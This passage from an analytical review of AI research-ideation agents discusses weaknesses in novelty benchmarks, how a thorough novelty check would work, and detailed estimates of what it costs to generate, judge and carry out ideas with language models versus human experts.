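These benchmarks treat reviewers' opinions as correct, but reviewers may not know the earlier work. The Stanford reviewers could search online but still missed the source of the "resonance" proposal. The judges in Ideation Arena were not supposed to consult outside papers.

Reviewers' judgments of novelty can also change with the description. In the Stanford execution study, novelty scores for the agent's ideas fell by about a point once reviewers had seen the finished work. For published papers at least, though, an abstract usually contains what a reviewer needs to know about the idea, so the harder part is knowing the other papers to compare it with. In a small check for *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a doctoral student examined remarks about novelty from reviews of 50 ICLR papers. Of the 47 remarks that a program had extracted correctly, only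 one concerned something missing from the paper's abstract.

Experts also disagree about novelty. Schopf and Färber collected 6,410 papers and dropped the 45% whose reviewers' novelty ratings differed by more than one point. Shahid and colleagues had two experts label ideas using only the papers supplied, and the experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68. In four of their eight disagreements, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper.

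RINoBench also leaves out many cases where a reviewer knew of relevant work that the submission didn't cite. Its related papers come from each submission's citations, and a filter removes ideas if the reviewers' reasons depend on a paper outside that list. If a reviewer pointed out that an uncited paper already contained the method, the idea would normally be dropped. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still miss the kind of copying that Gupta and Pruthi found.

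### What a sound novelty check would require

A sound novelty check would first divide the proposal into separate claims and restate each one in plain, standard terms. "Narrative Convergence" would become "generate several answers and choose the most common one", and a search for that description would be much more likely to find self-consistency. Results from the PAN competition suggest searching for each claim separately, combining keywords with embeddings, and examining far more than ten papers.

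The judge should then compare each claim with the full text of the closest papers and quote the passages that support its verdict. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that does this. Its developers ran it on more than 500 ICLR submissions, and a preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related papers that authors have overlooked. *NoveltyScope* (2026) adds a step that checks the quotations against the source text, because a model may misrepresent a paper plausibly. A judge that compares claims separately can also report that each part of a method is known but the combination is not, and leave the researcher to decide whether that is novel enough.

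Researchers also need to know how often a novelty check misses copied ideas and how often it rejects original ones. They could test it on a mixture of disguised copies and ideas for which experts have searched thoroughly without finding a source. With 100 ideas of each kind, both error rates would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Experts should also look for sources of the few proposals that reach the final selection. In a study comparing agents with people, they should search equally hard for sources of the human proposals, without knowing which proposals came from people.

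No collection of papers is complete, and *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) warns that the selection of literature may favour highly cited work and established research communities. It is therefore more accurate to report "no match in Semantic Scholar on 1 December" than to call an idea "novel". The date also helps the researcher decide when to repeat the search, since another group may publish the same idea before the project begins.

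## What an idea costs, and what a verdict costs

*Chain of Ideas* puts the cost of generating one idea and its experiment design with the CoI agent at $0.50, but doesn't itemise it. The preprint called this a "minimum cost", but the published version dropped that qualification.

Almost every step of the agent calls a language model. The agent keeps the cost down by using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to read the papers and by revising the experiment only once.

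### Re-estimating the $0.50

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens (what the model reads) cost less than output tokens (what it writes). The token counts in this table are assumptions, based on the agent's prompts, three chains of five papers and about 15,000 tokens per paper.

| Step | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens |
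|---|---|---|---|
| Read 15 papers in full | Cheap | 225,000 | 22,500 |
| Check relevance, summarise trends, write three ideas and check their novelty | Main | 78,000 | 12,000 |
| Compare the three ideas in both orders | Main | 21,000 | 1,200 |
| Design, review and revise the experiment | Main | 21,000 | 3,800 |

According to PE Collective's *GPT-4o Pricing* (2026), GPT-4o launched in May 2024 at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and dropped to $2.50 and $10 in October. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 and $0.60. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. OpenAI charged $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, which could do the reading.

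| Main model | Model that reads the papers | Estimated cost of one idea |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at its launch price | GPT-4o-mini | $0.90 |
| GPT-4o from October 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | $0.52 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | $0.44 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | $1.67 |

The published figure is therefore plausible, though it may describe a smaller run. With one chain instead of three, the estimate at launch prices falls to $0.37. Each draft that fails the novelty check adds about $0.09, since the agent has to write and check another. The choice of model to read the 15 papers affects the cost more than either, since using GPT-4o would have raised the cost of that step from $0.05 to $1.46.

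The price of the strongest models has not fallen since 2024. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The previous version of Fable cost $10 and $50, but the new prices are still above GPT-4o's at launch. Newer models also often reason at length before they answer, and companies charge for that reasoning as output. If reasoning made the main model's output five times as long, an idea would cost $1.12 with Sol and $4.39 with Astra. Users who can wait up to eight hours get 40% off OpenAI's standard rates. Under all of these assumptions, an idea costs less than $5.

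### More tokens did not reliably buy a better rank

In Ideation Arena, Chen and colleagues recorded the average number of tokens each system used per proposal. The 14 language models working alone averaged from 14,000 (GPT-4o) to 23,400 (GPT-5.1), and the ten agents averaged from 32,500 to 119,000. The table shows each agent's token use, both as a total and as a multiple of what its underlying model used alone, and the change in overall Elo rating.

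| Agent | Tokens on DeepSeek V3.2 | Change in rating | Tokens on GPT-4o | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Researcher | 99,100 (6.7×) | +177 | 74,600 (5.3×) | +142 |
| Virtual Scientists | 48,500 (3.3×) | −170 | 33,300 (2.4×) | +13 |
| ResearchAgent | 119,000 (8.0×) | −189 | 88,300 (6.3×) | +9 |
| SciMON | 32,600 (2.2×) | −228 | 32,500 (2.3×) | −102 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 104,500 (7.0×) | −279 | 77,200 (5.5×) | −155 |

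AI-Researcher was the only design whose extra tokens produced a clearly better rating. ResearchAgent on DeepSeek V3.2 used the most tokens of all 24 systems and ranked 17th. Across the leaderboard, the rank correlation between tokens and rating is −0.29, so systems that used more tokens tended to do slightly worse. Among the language models working alone, the correlation is 0.64, perhaps because the stronger models reason for longer and write fuller proposals.

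These counts come from agents with their search tools switched off. An agent that reads full papers can use far more tokens. The estimate for the CoI agent is about 385,000, most of them cheap. The counts also combine input and output tokens, so the dollar cost depends on the mix. At GPT-4o's later prices, a ResearchAgent proposal would cost between $0.22 and $0.88, and a proposal from GPT-4o alone between $0.03 and $0.14.

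DeepSeek V3.2 alone could have written eight proposals with the tokens that ResearchAgent used on one. Whether eight proposals are more useful than one depends on whether someone can pick out the best.

The cost of each distinct idea includes the cost of the drafts the agent discards. The Stanford agent kept about one draft in 20, so if a draft cost one cent, a distinct idea would cost about 20 cents.

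### What people cost

The two Stanford studies give the clearest prices for human work. Si and colleagues paid $300 for an idea and $25 for a review in the first study, and $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for carrying out a project in the second.

| Task | Average time | Payment | Payment per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an idea | 5.5 hours | $300 | $55 |
| Review a proposal | 32 minutes | $25 | $47 |
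| Carry out an idea | 103 hours | $2,660 | $26 |
| Review a finished project | 52.5 minutes | $50 | $57 |

The five best-rated idea writers each received another $1,000, which raises the average cost of an expert's idea to about $400, several hundred times the CoI agent's $0.50. Each proposal's two to four reviews cost $50 to $100 in total, which is also far more than it costs to have a model write a proposal.

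Execution costs far more than anything else. Payments to the people who carried out the 43 finished projects came to about $114,000, and the 181 reviews of their work added $9,050, or about $210 per project. A typical project therefore cost $2,870, excluding computing, which the team reimbursed separately.

The true cost of the labour is probably higher. Participants who carried out ideas earned less than half as much per hour as those who wrote them, partly because their reward included keeping the project and being able to publish it. At $55 an hour, 103 hours would cost about $5,700. A project that trains a large model or recruits patients could cost many times as much as these prompting studies.

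### The price of a tournament

One of the ten researchers judged each of Idea Arena's 1,400 comparisons. The model judge took two calls per comparison, or 2,800 in total. Each call covered all five criteria, so the extra criteria added almost nothing to the cost.

*Chain of Ideas* does not report what either set of verdicts cost, but other studies allow an estimate. The researchers whom Wen and colleagues recruited took about nine minutes per pair. At the Stanford reviewers' rate of $47 an hour, that is $7.10 per comparison, or about $9,900 for the tournament. If reading is most of the work, the cost can instead be estimated from the number of ideas read. The ten researchers each had 40 ideas to read, so at $25 per idea they would have cost $10,000 in total.

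Suppose each call to the model judge uses 3,500 input tokens, enough for the instructions and two proposals of about 1,100 words each, and 200 output tokens. The 2,800 calls would have cost $57 at GPT-4o's launch price. They would now cost $25 with GPT-6.2 Sol or $101 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the experts cost roughly 100 to 400 times as much as a model would.

The cost of ranking a large pool of ideas depends heavily on the tournament format. The table uses the same assumptions, with the model judging each pair in both orders and an expert judging it once.

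| Ideas | Format | Comparisons | Cost with GPT-6.2 Sol | Cost with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Round robin | 19,900 | $358 | $141,000 |
| 200 | Five Swiss rounds | 500 | $9 | $3,600 |
| 1,000 | Round robin | 499,500 | $8,990 | $3.5 million |
| 1,000 | Five Swiss rounds | 2,500 | $45 | $18,000 |

Five rounds separate a larger pool less well, leaving about 31 of 1,000 ideas unbeaten compared with six of 200. Two more rounds would reduce the 31 to about eight and add only $18 to the cost of model judging. A full round robin of 200 ideas isn't feasible with expert judges, but with a model judge it costs much less than carrying out one of the ideas, so price is a weak reason to accept a coarse ranking from a model.

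Extra verdicts do not remove a model's biases, however, so a laboratory could spend $358 on a very precise ranking that reflects how impressive the proposals sound rather than how good they are.

### The cost of a useful idea

The price of a proposal matters less to a laboratory than the price of one that works. This can be defined as

cost per useful idea = (generation + screening + execution of the selected ideas) / number that succeed.

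A laboratory needs to define "success" in advance, for example as beating existing methods or producing a publishable paper. The costs of generation and screening include those of the ideas it rejects, and the costs of execution include those of the projects that fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent writes 200 ideas at $1 each and that 10% of them would succeed if someone tried them. A model judge screens them all for $20. The laboratory then picks ten of the approved ideas at random and carries them out for $3,000 each. The total is $200 + $20 + $30,000 = $30,220.

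Let the judge's accuracy *a* be both the share of good ideas it approves and the share of bad ideas it rejects. If *b* is the share of good ideas in the pool, the share among the approved ideas is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 10% of 200 ideas are good (*b* = 10%), a judge that is right 70% of the time approves 14 of the 20 good ideas and 54 of the 180 bad ones. About 21% of the approved ideas are then good, so ten projects based on them produce about two successes.

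| Judge's accuracy (hypothetical) | Expected successes from ten projects | Cost per useful idea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.0 | $30,200 |
| 60% | 1.4 | $21,200 |
| 70% | 2.1 | $14,700 |
| 80% | 3.1 | $9,800 |
| 90% | 5.0 | $6,000 |

With a judge that is 60% accurate, making idea generation free would save $140 per useful idea, while raising the judge's accuracy to 70% would save about $6,500. The laboratory could spend up to $67 per idea on that improvement without losing money, enough for two expert reviews of every proposal.

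At $300 each, 200 ideas written by people would cost $60,000, twice as much as the ten projects, and nobody would commission that many to discard 190. Language models make large pools affordable, but a large pool is useful only with a judge who can find the good ideas in it.

Experts and models can share the screening. Suppose a model with 70% accuracy approves 68 of the 200 ideas, and experts with 80% accuracy then review those 68 for $75 each. If the model's mistakes and the experts' mistakes are independent, about half of the ideas that pass both checks are good, and a useful idea costs $6,900, including its share of the $5,100 spent on reviews. If the same persuasive writing misleads both, the expert reviews add less and may cost more than they save.

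A more expensive generator can also be worth its price if its ideas are better. Suppose a stronger model costs $4.39 per idea and raises the share of good ideas from 10% to 15%. Even with a judge that is only 60% accurate, a useful idea would cost about $14,800, nearly the same as with the cheaper generator and a 70% accurate one. The Ideation Arena results are a reason not to assume that a higher price brings this improvement.

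No study has measured the two quantities that matter most here, which are the share of an agent's ideas that would succeed and how accurately a judge can predict which ones would. Published accuracy figures cannot be used in the table as they are, because they measure agreement with reviewers or success on pairs of published methods.

Si and colleagues suggest training models on past results to estimate which ideas will work, because execution is expensive. Automating execution is the other way to lower the cost. Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5.2 for research loops in which it runs experiments, measures the results and makes improvements. If an agent could carry out each of the 200 hypothetical ideas for $50, trying all of them would cost $10,200 including generation, or $510 for each of the 20 successes. Using a 60%-accurate judge to select ten ideas and carrying out only those would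 cost $504 per success, but would find only one or two of the 20.

Screening would then hardly matter, as long as a benchmark score was enough to tell whether each project had succeeded. But if people had to review the results at the execution study's rate of $210 per project, the reviews would cost four times as much as the experiments.
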